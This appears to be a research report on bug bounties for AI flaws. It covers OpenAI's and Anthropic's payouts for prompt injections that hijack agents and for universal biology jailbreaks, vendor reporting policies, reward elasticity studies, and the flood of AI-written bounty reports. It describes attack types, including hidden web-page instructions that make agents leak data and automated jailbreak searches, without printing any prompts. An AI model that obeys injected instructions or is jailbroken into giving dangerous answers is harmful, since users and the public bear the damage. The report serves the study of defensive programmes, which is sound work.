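OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March to cover harm that doesn't count as a conventional security flaw. Examples include a web page whose hidden text makes an agent leak its user's data, an agent that does something forbidden at scale on OpenAI's own website, and a way to get round an account ban. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that rewards go up to $7,500.

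OpenAI pays for a prompt injection that hijacks an agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This makes reports easier to check. Someone who tries an attack that works 50% of the time has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in five tries, whereas an attack that works 10% of the time needs 33 tries for the same chance. But the rule excludes some attacks that could do a lot of damage. If 10,000 agents read a web page with hidden instructions that work 10% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 1,000 of them.

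When OpenAI set the $7,500 ceiling, it was slightly above the $6,500 in the company's example of an account takeover. The November increase covered the security programme, so unless OpenAI has also raised its safety rewards, someone who steals data by hijacking an agent may now earn much less than someone who steals the same data through faulty code. The finder doesn't fully control which scale applies, because OpenAI can move reports between the two programmes.

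### Universal jailbreaks

In the biology bounty round that opened in April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five set questions about biology (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). The prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned this round into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.6 has been the target since the GPT-5.5 round ended on 27 July. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted.

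Anthropic uses a set of biological questions, which it shows only to accepted participants. It pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, so a jailbreak that draws out vague answers earns less. Testers get free access to a copy of the company's latest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic also wants the programme to be the one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public, though it reserves the top reward for new ones.

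For the maximum reward, OpenAI's April rules required one prompt that worked on every question, while Anthropic requires a general technique, which a tester might carry out with differently worded prompts. A method could therefore qualify at Anthropic but not at OpenAI.

These offers are recent. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks, at up to $25,000. It found no such bounty at xAI or at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

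### What 264 vendors accept

Most AI companies have not said whether they want reports of AI flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the retitled version of their paper. They drew the sample from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. They counted each company once, then looked for a reporting policy on bug bounty platforms, in search results, on the company's website and in security.txt files, which list where researchers should send reports.

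They found policies or contact details for 168 vendors and sorted all 264 into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 vendors, 17%).** These mention AI flaws and offer some way to report them. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29 add AI to their existing rules, and eight send AI reports to a separate channel that doesn't pay.
- **Silent (115 vendors, 44%).** These accept reports of security flaws but don't mention AI in their own policies. They may still act on an AI report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, although its policy says nothing about AI.
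- **Restrictive (103 vendors, 39%).** Only seven of these explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel that the researchers could find.

The latest policy changes in the study are from August 2025, so some of its classifications are out of date. For example, it lists OpenAI among the eight vendors with an unpaid channel, but OpenAI has since started paying for some AI flaws that aren't security flaws.

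Vendors whose policies mention AI accept reports of some flaws much more readily than others. Among the policies that discuss each flaw, all nine accept unauthorised access to data, nine out of ten accept model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers), and 10 out of 14 accept prompt injection. Only 3 out of 11 accept jailbreaks, and 1 out of 7 accepts hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These samples are small, so the 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks may not hold across the industry.

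Companies generally pay at least as much for AI flaws as for conventional flaws of similar severity. Of the 33 bounty programs with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale for both, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No program's maximum for an AI flaw was higher than its maximum for a conventional one.

#### How policies compare with research and incidents

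Piao and colleagues compared the policies with papers from four computer security conferences and with about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The policies tended to address problems later than the papers and incidents did. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Tripadvisor's policy was the first in the sample to mention AI, in December 2018, and it excluded the company's AI product. The delay was shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely known after ChatGPT came out.

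Policies and research papers concentrate on technical attacks, such as stealing a model or feeding it misleading inputs, which account for less than 10% of the incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about them.

This is weak evidence that companies are paying for the wrong things. The database relies heavily on news coverage, and a company may not know its model has been stolen or may not disclose it. A chatbot can also mislead people without being attacked, so the 41% is a poor measure of how much harm jailbreaks do. The delay may also be shorter than it looks, because a vendor can accept reports of AI flaws under its general rules before it mentions AI by name.

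### Why Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its programme:

- A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, which makes the harm to users hard to assess.
- Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same.
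- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be impossible.

The point about sessions is true of Google's users, but it doesn't cover harm to other people. Someone who gets weapons instructions from a chatbot could use them to hurt others, even though their own account is unharmed. Google did acknowledge in the same post that jailbreaks have real negative effects.

Duplicates are a more serious practical problem. If a company paid a tester $50,000 for each of 40 rewordings of the same jailbreak, the bill would be $2 million. Anthropic avoids this by paying only for novel jailbreaks and judging them at its sole discretion. As a result, a tester can spend weeks on a jailbreak without knowing whether the company will count it as new.

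Developers can't fix every jailbreak because the supply is endless, but each report can still be useful. The experiments on retraining classifiers showed that a developer can often use one example to block related attacks.

Google's current programme still excludes jailbreaks, and it also excludes prompt injection on its own. SecurityWeek reports that the company told researchers a reward programme isn't the right format for "content-related issues" and asked them to use the feedback tools inside its products instead. Google does pay for attacks that change a victim's account or leak their data, so it seems to base rewards on the effect on the victim rather than the technique.

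Google (2023) had earlier excluded harmful uses of its AI that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that anyone could find online. That rule is closer to Anthropic's later idea of capability gain, and on its own it would still allow payment for a jailbreak that gave an attacker something new.

Meta asks for reports of privacy or security issues in its language models, such as ways to extract training data, which implicitly excludes jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues quote Meta as excluding some AI issues because researchers cannot consistently reproduce them. SpaceXAI runs a public bounty on HackerOne. Its rules, from when the company was called xAI, exclude findings with negligible security impact and "highly speculative reports about theoretical damage". Staff could use either exclusion to reject a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm.

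Finders may also be able to sell flaws to 0DIN, which lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark among the models it covers. The only type of flaw it marks as not applicable to them is prompt extraction, which means getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions.

### Why a data leak is easier to sell than a jailbreak

The usual explanation is that a data leak has an obvious victim, a definite fix and simple proof. If faulty code exposes private chats, the leak harms the company's own customers, engineers can correct the code, and the finder can prove the flaw by reading messages from a test account. A jailbreak often has no obvious victim or definite fix, and staff have to judge whether the model's answer was dangerous.

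The reasons companies give for excluding AI flaws partly support this. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the flaws weren't reproducible. Only two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the flaws. These reasons apply to AI flaws in general, not just jailbreaks, but they suggest that doubts about whether a flaw is harmful or reproducible matter more to most vendors than the lack of a fix.

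The biology bounties are a good test because a biological jailbreak has no definite fix and could harm anyone. The rewards below are OpenAI's, except where the table names Anthropic.

| Flaw | Who suffers | Definite fix? | How the finder proves it | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code exposes private chats | Customers | Usually | Shows the exposed data | $100,000 before bonuses |
| Prompt injection hijacks an agent | Customers | No | Shows that it works at least half the time | $7,500 |
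| Universal jailbreak for biology | Possibly anyone | No | Gets answers to set questions | $50,000 |
| Universal jailbreak for hacking | Owners of the systems attacked | No | Has to show what it adds to existing tools | Nothing at Anthropic |
| Jailbreak makes the chatbot rude | Hardly anyone | No | Shows the answer | Nothing |

OpenAI's biology reward is higher than the $30,000 base reward for an ordinary critical security flaw. Before the November increase, it was nearly eight times the $6,500 in the account-takeover example. So a jailbreak can earn more than a data leak, and a company can pay well for a problem that has no definite fix. It can also pay well when the potential victims aren't its customers, because it may expect to share the blame for a biological attack even if none of its customers were hurt.

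The biology programmes make it much easier to prove that a jailbreak is dangerous. The company writes the questions in advance, so it decides what counts as dangerous before any report arrives, and staff can mark the answers against a rubric. This is harder to do for hacking, where a harmless request and a dangerous one can look identical. That may be why Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks but doesn't pay for them.

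It isn't enough for a problem to be easy to prove. Anyone can show that a chatbot was rude, but OpenAI won't pay for that. The potential harm also has to be large. In biology, the potential harm is very large and a company can set the questions in advance, so we can't tell from these programmes which of the two matters more.

The strength of a company's safeguards probably affects its willingness to pay too, because a high price per jailbreak is much easier to afford when testers are unlikely to find many. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whose developers do offer bounties. At OpenAI's price of $50,000 each, the Grok jailbreaks would cost $22.4 million, although many would presumably count as duplicates. Bounties may have helped OpenAI and Anthropic build their safeguards, but the companies may also have waited to offer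 large rewards until their defences were hard to break.

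## Do higher rewards bring in more serious flaws?

For ordinary software, higher rewards probably bring in more of the most valuable reports but have little effect on the total number. The best evidence comes from Google, which more than tripled its top reward in July 2024. Reports of its most valuable bugs then rose sharply, at a cost of roughly $17,000 for each extra one. All of this evidence is about conventional security flaws, so any answer for jailbreaks is an inference from a different kind of product.

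### Google's 2024 increase

Google had barely changed the rewards in its main bug bounty since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the maximum for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for its least important products unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used this change to test how researchers respond to higher rewards. Everyone on the team had a Google affiliation, which gave them access to internal records but also means that Google was studying its own programme.

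The study counted 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024, excluding duplicates, reports that weren't about vulnerabilities, and bugs from special events and grants. For comparison, it used two Google programmes with unchanged rewards, which had received 367 bugs from 199 researchers.

The total rose from 35.4 bugs a month to 48.3, or about 37%, compared with a rise of 11% in the comparison programmes. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but the total might have been growing anyway, so Wang and colleagues also looked for a sudden jump. They fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts afterwards, then measured the gap between the lines at the date of the change. The estimated jump was about 10 bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28, so the test is consistent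 with no effect.

The evidence is better for valuable bugs, which the study identifies in three ways:

- **Top-tier:** the flaw is in one of Google's most sensitive domains, where it could have a global impact.
- **High-severity:** Google's reviewers rated the attack as high or critical.
- **High-merit:** the reviewers marked the report as exceptionally good.

One bug can belong to all three groups. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero.

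| Bugs | Rise in monthly average | p-value | Estimated jump in July 2024 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 0.007 | 10.1 | 0.27 |
| Top-tier | 3.0 | Below 0.001 | 2.3 | 0.03 |
| High-merit | 3.2 | Below 0.001 | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| High-severity | 5.5 | 0.02 | 6.3 | 0.42 |

Only top-tier bugs show a statistically significant result on both tests at the usual 5% level. The study's figures imply that the number of these bugs at Google rose from about one every three months to more than three a month. For high-merit bugs, the test for a sudden jump narrowly misses significance. That test may be too strict, because a researcher who starts looking in July may not find anything until October.

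Google's cloud products accounted for about 40% of the main programme's bugs before October 2024, when Google gave them their own bounty, which brought extra publicity. When Wang and colleagues excluded all cloud bugs, the total no longer rose, but the number of top-tier and high-merit bugs still did.

Some of the top-tier increase could also reflect a change in how reviewers sorted bugs, because Google's reward table before July 2024 had no column for "Tier 0", the name it now uses for these domains. The high-merit figures are less likely to be affected, though reviewers' standards for an exceptional report could have changed too.

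The effect of Google's higher rewards may not last. Top-tier and high-merit reports tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier flaws. But by then other companies had raised their rewards and AI tools for bug hunting had spread, so the later figures are weak evidence of the effect of Google's increase.

### What each extra bug cost

The elasticity of supply is the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in reward. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of flaws. High-merit bugs rose by 211% while the average reward for them rose by 157%:

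211% ÷ 157% = 1.34

High-severity bugs rose by 55% while their average reward rose by 230%:

55% ÷ 230% = 0.24

An extra bug cost Google almost the same in both groups, based on the study's averages, which include monthly payments before and after the change. This is despite the figures above, which make high-merit bugs look more than five times as responsive to money.

| | All bugs | High-severity | High-merit |
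|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs a month, before and after | 35.4 → 48.3 | 9.9 → 15.3 | 1.5 → 4.7 |
| Average reward, before and after | $1,507 → $4,175 | $2,292 → $7,558 | $5,064 → $13,017 |
| Monthly spending, before and after | $53,000 → $202,000 | $23,000 → $116,000 | $8,000 → $61,000 |
| Elasticity | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.34 |
| Cost of each extra bug | About $11,500 | About $17,100 | About $16,800 |

A company that raises a reward pays more for the extra flaws and also for the flaws it would have received anyway. The cost of each extra flaw is therefore

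new reward + (old reward ÷ elasticity)

Each additional high-merit bug cost Google about $13,000 for the bug itself and $3,800 for the raise on bugs that would have arrived anyway. For a high-severity bug, the figures were about $7,600 and $9,500. High-merit bugs had the higher elasticity, but Google paid so much more for each one that the total cost per additional bug was about $17,000 in both groups. Elasticity also makes increases in small groups look larger, because going from 1.5 bugs a month to 4.7 is a large percentage increase but only about three more bugs.

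Whether a report is worth $17,000 depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose an attack using the flaw would cost Google $1 million. If the chance of an attacker finding the flaw were 5.7%, RAND's estimate of rediscovery within a year, the expected loss would be $57,000, more than Google paid for the report. If the chance were 1%, the expected loss would be $10,000 and Google would have overpaid. The calculation also assumes that Google's own staff wouldn't have found the flaw, a question Wang and colleagues leave open.

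None of these elasticities is precise. The 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.58 for high-severity bugs and 0.36 to 5.39 for high-merit ones, so the true value for high-merit bugs could easily be below 1. For top-tier bugs the estimate is 7.24, with an interval of 2.20 to 32.44. Researchers had reported so few top-tier bugs before the change that one or two more would have shifted the estimate a lot. The interval suggests a strong response but is too wide to be much use to a company choosing a reward.

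The average reward is also an imperfect measure of the price Google offers, because it depends partly on which bugs researchers report. In the comparison programmes, the average reward rose by 76% even though the published rewards stayed much the same. If better bugs account for part of the 230% increase in the average reward for high-severity flaws, the price rose by less than 230% and the true elasticity is higher than 0.24.

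### Who found the extra bugs

Both existing researchers and newcomers contributed. Veterans, who had reported to the programme before the increase, found more top-tier and high-merit bugs than in earlier periods. Over the same months, the share of bugs from Google's middle tier fell by about half. Many veterans could probably have found better bugs all along, and the new rewards made the extra work worthwhile.

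The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them were much more productive in their first six months than earlier newcomers had been. Most newcomers still never found a valid bug.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the programme attracts two kinds of researchers. Incidental researchers come across a flaw while using a product and report it if the reward justifies the paperwork. Paying them more changes little. Professional researchers earn much of their income from bounties and decide where to look partly by comparing rewards.

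The productive newcomers may have been more skilled than earlier ones, worked harder, or come from other companies' programmes. If they switched from other companies, those companies lost some of what Google gained, and raising rewards across the whole industry would achieve less than Google's increase did on its own. The study found that few of the newcomers had reported to other Google programmes, but it has no other data on what they did before.

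### Why the HackerOne estimate looks different

An earlier study, *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), found that bounty hunters barely respond to money. It used more than 3,800 monthly observations of individual programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other companies, from August 2014 to January 2020. For a typical programme, it estimated the elasticity of hunters' response to rewards at between 0.1 and 0.2.

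The typical programme received four valid reports a month. In the main regression, doubling the bounty adds about 0.55 reports a month, or roughly one more every two months. Sridhar and Ng conclude that hackers care mostly about things other than money, such as experience and reputation, and that small companies can therefore run useful bounties on small budgets. HackerOne, which employed Ng, has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells bounty programmes to such companies.

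They acknowledge that the estimate is probably too low because they couldn't account for severity. A month with one serious flaw and a large payment can look like evidence that high rewards bring in few reports. They used statistical techniques to separate cause from effect for two other factors, the speed of fixes and the arrival of new programmes, but not for the bounty itself. The elasticity is therefore closer to a careful correlation than to an experimental result.

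Even so, the two studies' results are closer than they seem. Google's elasticity for all bugs was 0.21, almost the same as the top of the HackerOne range. The large response at Google was limited to a few valuable bugs, and Sridhar and Ng had no way to identify such bugs in the HackerOne data.

The overall elasticity can be low even when one group of researchers responds strongly to higher rewards. Suppose incidental researchers report 90 flaws with an elasticity of 0.1, and professionals report 10 with an elasticity of 1.3. If the company doubles its rewards, incidental researchers report 99 flaws and professionals report 23. The total rises from 100 to 122, an overall elasticity of only 0.22.

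HackerOne's programme managers described the same split to Sridhar and Ng, saying that beginners care least about price and the best hackers care most. The best hackers' sensitivity to price matters because the top 7% of hackers submitted nearly 40% of valid reports.

Programmes also need to pay more over time to get the same results. Sridhar and Ng found that older programmes received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than younger ones, a large drop given that the typical programme gets four. Adding new products for people to search may soften the decline. They found no clear sign that new programmes took reports away from existing ones. This is mild evidence against the idea that Google just drew its newcomers from other programmes, though the bounty market was much smaller at the time of the study.

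### What bounty hunters say they want

Wang and colleagues report that bounty hunters rated rewards among their most important motives in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, a 2023 survey by Akgul and colleagues. Elasticity could still be low, because it measures the effect of offering more money, while the ratings indicate whether money matters at all. For example, someone may refuse to write up a flaw for nothing, gladly do it for $500, and not search any harder for $1,000.

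Bounty hunters also depend on the money to very different degrees. Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It* describes HackerOne data on nearly 1,700 researchers, about 14% of whom got at least 90% of their income from bounties. Another 25% got at least half. Only about 3% earned $100,000 a year or more. A reward that hardly interests an engineer in California may be several months' pay for someone in a poorer country, so a single elasticity can't describe how all researchers respond to higher rewards.

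Some practitioners think how a company treats researchers matters more than how much it pays them. In Help Net Security's *How to get better results from bug bounty programs without wasting money* (2025), they recommend fast replies from a human, respectful feedback, honesty about delays and public recognition. In the HackerOne data, Sridhar and Ng found no clear link between how quickly a company resolved reports and how many it received. That result neither confirms nor refutes the advice, because a company can reply quickly and still take months to fix a flaw.

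### A race between researchers and attackers

The number of reports doesn't show whether researchers find flaws before attackers do. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models the search for a severe flaw as a race. The vendor first chooses a release date and a bounty. Expert researchers and attackers then decide how hard to search, and only the first to find the flaw gains anything.

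If searching costs both sides the same, their efforts are

researcher's effort = K × (p + r) ÷ [c × (n + m)]

attacker's effort = K × W ÷ [c × (n + m)]

- K is the chance that the product contains a severe flaw.
- p is the bounty, and r is what the finder gains in reputation.
- W is the attacker's gain from using the flaw.
- c sets the cost of searching, which rises faster than effort does.
- n is the number of expert researchers, and m is the number of attackers.

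The chance that one of the researchers wins is

n ÷ (n + m) × [1 + m ÷ (n + m − 1) × (researcher's effort − attacker's effort)]

If everyone searches equally hard, the researchers' chance of finding a flaw first equals their share of the people searching. A higher bounty makes the researchers search harder, which raises that chance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four researchers and six attackers are looking for a flaw that certainly exists. An attacker would gain $100,000 from it, c is $20,000, and the finder gains no reputation.

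| Bounty | Researcher's effort | Attacker's effort | Chance that a researcher finds it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 33% |
| $100,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| $150,000 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 47% |

Tripling the bounty helps, but attackers still win more than half the time because there are more of them. The bounty that maximises the vendor's profit is

p = ½ × (L + W − r) − F

L is the vendor's loss if an attacker wins the race. F depends on how much searching costs and how many people are in the race, and is $150,000 in this example. If the vendor would lose $400,000, its best bounty is $100,000. Each extra dollar that attackers could gain raises the best bounty by 50 cents, because researchers have to search harder to keep up, while each extra dollar's worth of reputation for researchers lowers it by 50 cents. A company that makes its testers keep their findings secret may therefore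 have to pay them more.

L leaves out harm to everyone else. If an attack also did $100,000 of harm to people who weren't the vendor's customers, a vendor that counted it would offer $150,000 instead of $100,000. This omission is likely to make jailbreak bounties too low, unless the developer expects to bear much of that harm itself.

A bounty doesn't necessarily make the product safer at launch. In the model, a vendor with a bounty earns more than one without, but it also releases its software earlier and with more flaws, because it expects researchers to find some of them later. Oyama and colleagues add the cost of checking reports to the model, which can reduce the vendor's benefit.

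The model's simplest assumptions may overstate how useful bounties are. Under them, somebody always finds the flaw if it exists, and even a researcher who makes no effort has some chance of winning the race to find it. But many flaws go unnoticed for years, and reporting one that no attacker would have found doesn't prevent an attack. The model fits popular products best, where attackers are already searching for flaws.

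Economists also disagree about what a bounty does to attackers. In the version above, attackers search equally hard whatever the bounty. When Gal-Or and colleagues calculate the odds from the ratio of efforts instead of the difference, a higher bounty discourages attackers. In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in *Management Science*, each hacker chooses between claiming the bounty and misusing the flaw. A bounty turns some potential attackers into researchers, but the remaining attackers may search harder. In this model, bounties still improve security overall, and a company should sometimes lower its reward as more hackers become willing to cooperate.

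### Is there an illicit price to beat?

Some people who find software flaws can sell them to attackers. According to Oyama and colleagues, Allodi found that exploits on underground markets cost about as much as legitimate bounties pay, or more, and that new exploits arrive slowly. Exploit brokers, who buy flaws and may resell them to people who want to use them, can offer orders of magnitude more than a bounty, though Wang and colleagues say brokers want only a narrow selection of flaws.

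Some indirect evidence suggests that black-market prices affect reporting. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, suggested that hackers report flaws when the company pays better than the black market would. If he is right, banks should get fewer reports than social media companies, because criminals can easily make money from a bank's flaws. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, and retailers about 1.4 fewer. But they say these differences fall short of the usual 5% significance level, and banks may get fewer reports because they have better defences.

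A bounty can attract serious flaws without matching the highest illicit offer. Google attracted more top-tier bugs with a maximum reward of $101,010, even though brokers were offering far more for some flaws. Many researchers would never sell to criminals, and others would worry about prison or not getting paid. Google's result shows that it can buy more flaws from people willing to deal with it, but not that it bought any that would otherwise have gone to an attacker.

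HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes the company's work with MIT and Harvard researchers, also concludes that price alone doesn't control the market. It recommends paying for tools and techniques that help people find flaws, as a more efficient way for defenders to deplete attackers' stock of secret flaws. Such tools could also help with jailbreaks, since one automated search can test many combinations of known techniques.

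None of these sources records what anyone has paid for a jailbreak on an illicit market. The cost of finding one gives a rough upper limit on the price, because a buyer has little reason to pay much more than the search would cost. FAR.AI's automated search found universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, so an attacker with similar tools wouldn't pay thousands of dollars for one. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so its tests give no upper limit for those models. If a valuable illicit market exists, it is probably for jailbreaks of the best-defended models.

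Jailbreaks are also risky to buy, which should lower their price. The seller might sell the same prompt to other people or post it on X, and the developer of a hosted model might patch it the next day. But someone planning a single attack might need the jailbreak to work only once, and might pay a great deal for it.

For many finders, the main alternative to a bounty is probably publishing for free. A well-known jailbreaker can gain followers and job offers by posting a prompt, and may get neither from a confidential report. In the race model's terms, the developer has to compete with the reputation the finder would gain from publishing, even if no criminal is bidding.

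### Why these results may not apply to jailbreaks

Google's programme didn't pay for jailbreaks, and HackerOne's records mostly predate ChatGPT. The skills also differ, so someone who can break into a cloud server may be no good at getting a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, and vice versa. If few people can break the strongest safeguards, doubling the reward may make them work longer without producing many more jailbreaks, but if thousands could learn, a higher reward might attract many new people.

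Estimating an elasticity also requires counting jailbreaks, and the count depends on when two jailbreaks are treated as the same. A developer that counted every rewording separately would measure a much larger response to a reward than one that counted only new techniques.

The design of jailbreak bounties makes the effect of higher rewards even harder to measure. When only the first person to find a universal jailbreak wins the full prize, the number of winners is either zero or one, and an increase from zero to one can't be expressed as a meaningful percentage. Restricting entry to approved testers may also keep out productive newcomers like those who joined Google's programme. A higher reward could bring more applications, but the developer would decide how many to accept.

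OpenAI doubled its biology reward in July 2026, but this does not cleanly repeat Google's study because the company also removed the programme's end date and switched to a newer target model that month. Testers may now find fewer jailbreaks because the new model is harder to break, or more because they have more time, regardless of the reward. To isolate the effect of the reward, OpenAI would have to change it while keeping the model, the questions and the rules the same, and publish how many people tried as well as how many succeeded.

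## What happens to bounties when AI tools write the reports?

With AI tools, writing a vulnerability report takes almost no effort, but somebody still has to check it. Bounties therefore attract many more reports, and checking them can cost more than paying bounties for the real flaws. In 2026 several software projects and companies stopped paying for reports or stopped accepting them, and bounty platforms made reports harder to submit. These changes reduce the work of checking, but they also discourage honest researchers and do not hinder attackers.

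### curl with and without rewards

curl is a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its bounty opened in April 2019, paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and closed on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, blamed AI-written junk ("slop"), worse reports from humans, and people who tried harder to make a flaw look critical than to help fix it. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had described real vulnerabilities. From 2025, fewer than 5% did.

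That fall makes each real flaw much more expensive. The cost of one confirmed flaw is

reward + (cost of checking a report ÷ share of reports that are valid)

curl's average reward was about $1,150. If checking a report took $300 of staff time (an invented figure), it would add $2,000 to the cost of a confirmed flaw when 15% of reports are valid, and $6,000 when 5% are.

Sending low-quality AI-written reports can still be profitable. If a report costs $1 to produce and has a 1% chance of earning $1,000, the sender makes $9 on average, while the project spends $300 checking it.

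LWN reports that Stenberg had tried milder remedies first. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. He decided against an entry fee because international payments are burdensome to administer and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

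He suspected that the money explained much of the flood of reports. But HackerOne's figures showed that reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year, so money can't be the whole explanation.

Reports then fell sharply in February, but this is also hard to interpret because curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time as it dropped rewards. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying, and the reports came back in greater numbers and at much higher quality. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) declared the slop era over, and daily.dev's summary of it puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15–16%. Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when asked what curl had done to improve the reports.

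By May, according to *The pressure*, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If 15% of reports are valid, the work of checking reports per real flaw is back to its old level, but the total work is four to five times as great. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours. The flaws were real but minor, and curl had last published a high-severity vulnerability in October 2023.

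### Bugcrowd and Google

Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for OpenAI and other companies, announced in March 2026 that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. It attributed the growth to novices using AI agents, automated pipelines that submit reports in bulk, and security firms that appeared to be training AI systems on its decisions. These firms sent vague reports from multiple fake accounts to learn which ones Bugcrowd would accept. Lower rewards wouldn't necessarily stop them, because they can learn from rejections too.

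The 334% figure comes from Bugcrowd, which sells report checking as a service. But other programmes had similar problems. Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also stopped taking new reports. Intel suspended its bounty too, though Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* notes that the company hasn't confirmed AI was the reason.

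Google tried stricter rules before it stopped accepting reports. In March it began to require stronger proof for some flaws in its open-source software and dropped rewards for some minor ones (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some AI-written reports had described imaginary ways to trigger a flaw, and others had described real coding mistakes that no attacker could reach. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) presented the change as a ban on AI-written reports, but in the statement it quotes, Google asked only for better proof.

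On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bug bounty, which covers projects such as Go and Angular. It said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid but gave no number. Google may still accept some flaws through its cloud bounty and is sending researchers to its other programmes, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), so the halt is narrower than some headlines suggest. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

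### Rules that make reports harder to submit

Oyama and colleagues list many of the rules that platforms and companies have introduced. Most are meant to stop people from sending careless reports, but each can also stop someone from reporting a real flaw.

| Rule | Example | Who else it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Working proof | GitHub has required a demonstration of each flaw since May 2026 | People who can't prove a flaw without attacking someone |
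| Deposit | Cantina keeps the money if a report is spam | People with little cash or no bank account |
| Cap | Immunefi allows new researchers one report a day until their first paid one | Newcomers with several real flaws |
| Track record | Node.js blocks researchers who have no reputation score on HackerOne | All newcomers |
| Identity check | Bugcrowd has required one for its managed bounties since May 2026 | People who need to stay anonymous |
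| Suspension | Bugcrowd may suspend an account for 30 days after ten invalid AI-written reports in a row | Honest beginners who trust their tools too much |

A deposit can discourage careless senders with little effect on careful ones. In the earlier example, a $10 deposit that the sender loses on rejection would turn an average gain of $9 into a loss of about $1. A researcher whose reports are valid half the time would lose an average of $5 from an expected reward of $500. Cantina refunds deposits on reports that it rejects but considers honest, so a careful researcher there should lose even less.

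Demands for proof can lead bounty staff to reject reports of real problems. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported private keys it had found exposed. Staff closed some of the reports without paying because GitGuardian hadn't shown that the keys could be exploited. Showing that would have required using the keys in an attack.

Bugcrowd advises against rejecting every report that involves AI, because AI detectors make too many mistakes and some of the best researchers use AI. Its *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* recommends that no human look at a report until it includes a reproducible proof or passes an automatic check.

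### Do entry rules help the company that pays?

Oyama and colleagues add two costs to the race model, in which researchers and attackers compete to find a severe flaw first. Researchers now pay a cost to take part, such as the time needed to write a proof, and the vendor pays to check reports. The model has three steps:

1. The vendor posts a bounty.
2. Researchers join until the next one would expect to earn too little from searching to cover the cost of taking part.
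3. Researchers and attackers decide how hard to search. Attackers don't use the platform, so its rules cost them nothing and their number stays the same.

The vendor's expected cost, in simplified notation, is

K × (A × L + R × p) + β × n × e

As in the original race model, K is the chance of a severe flaw, L is the vendor's loss from an attack, p is the bounty and n is the number of researchers. The other symbols are:

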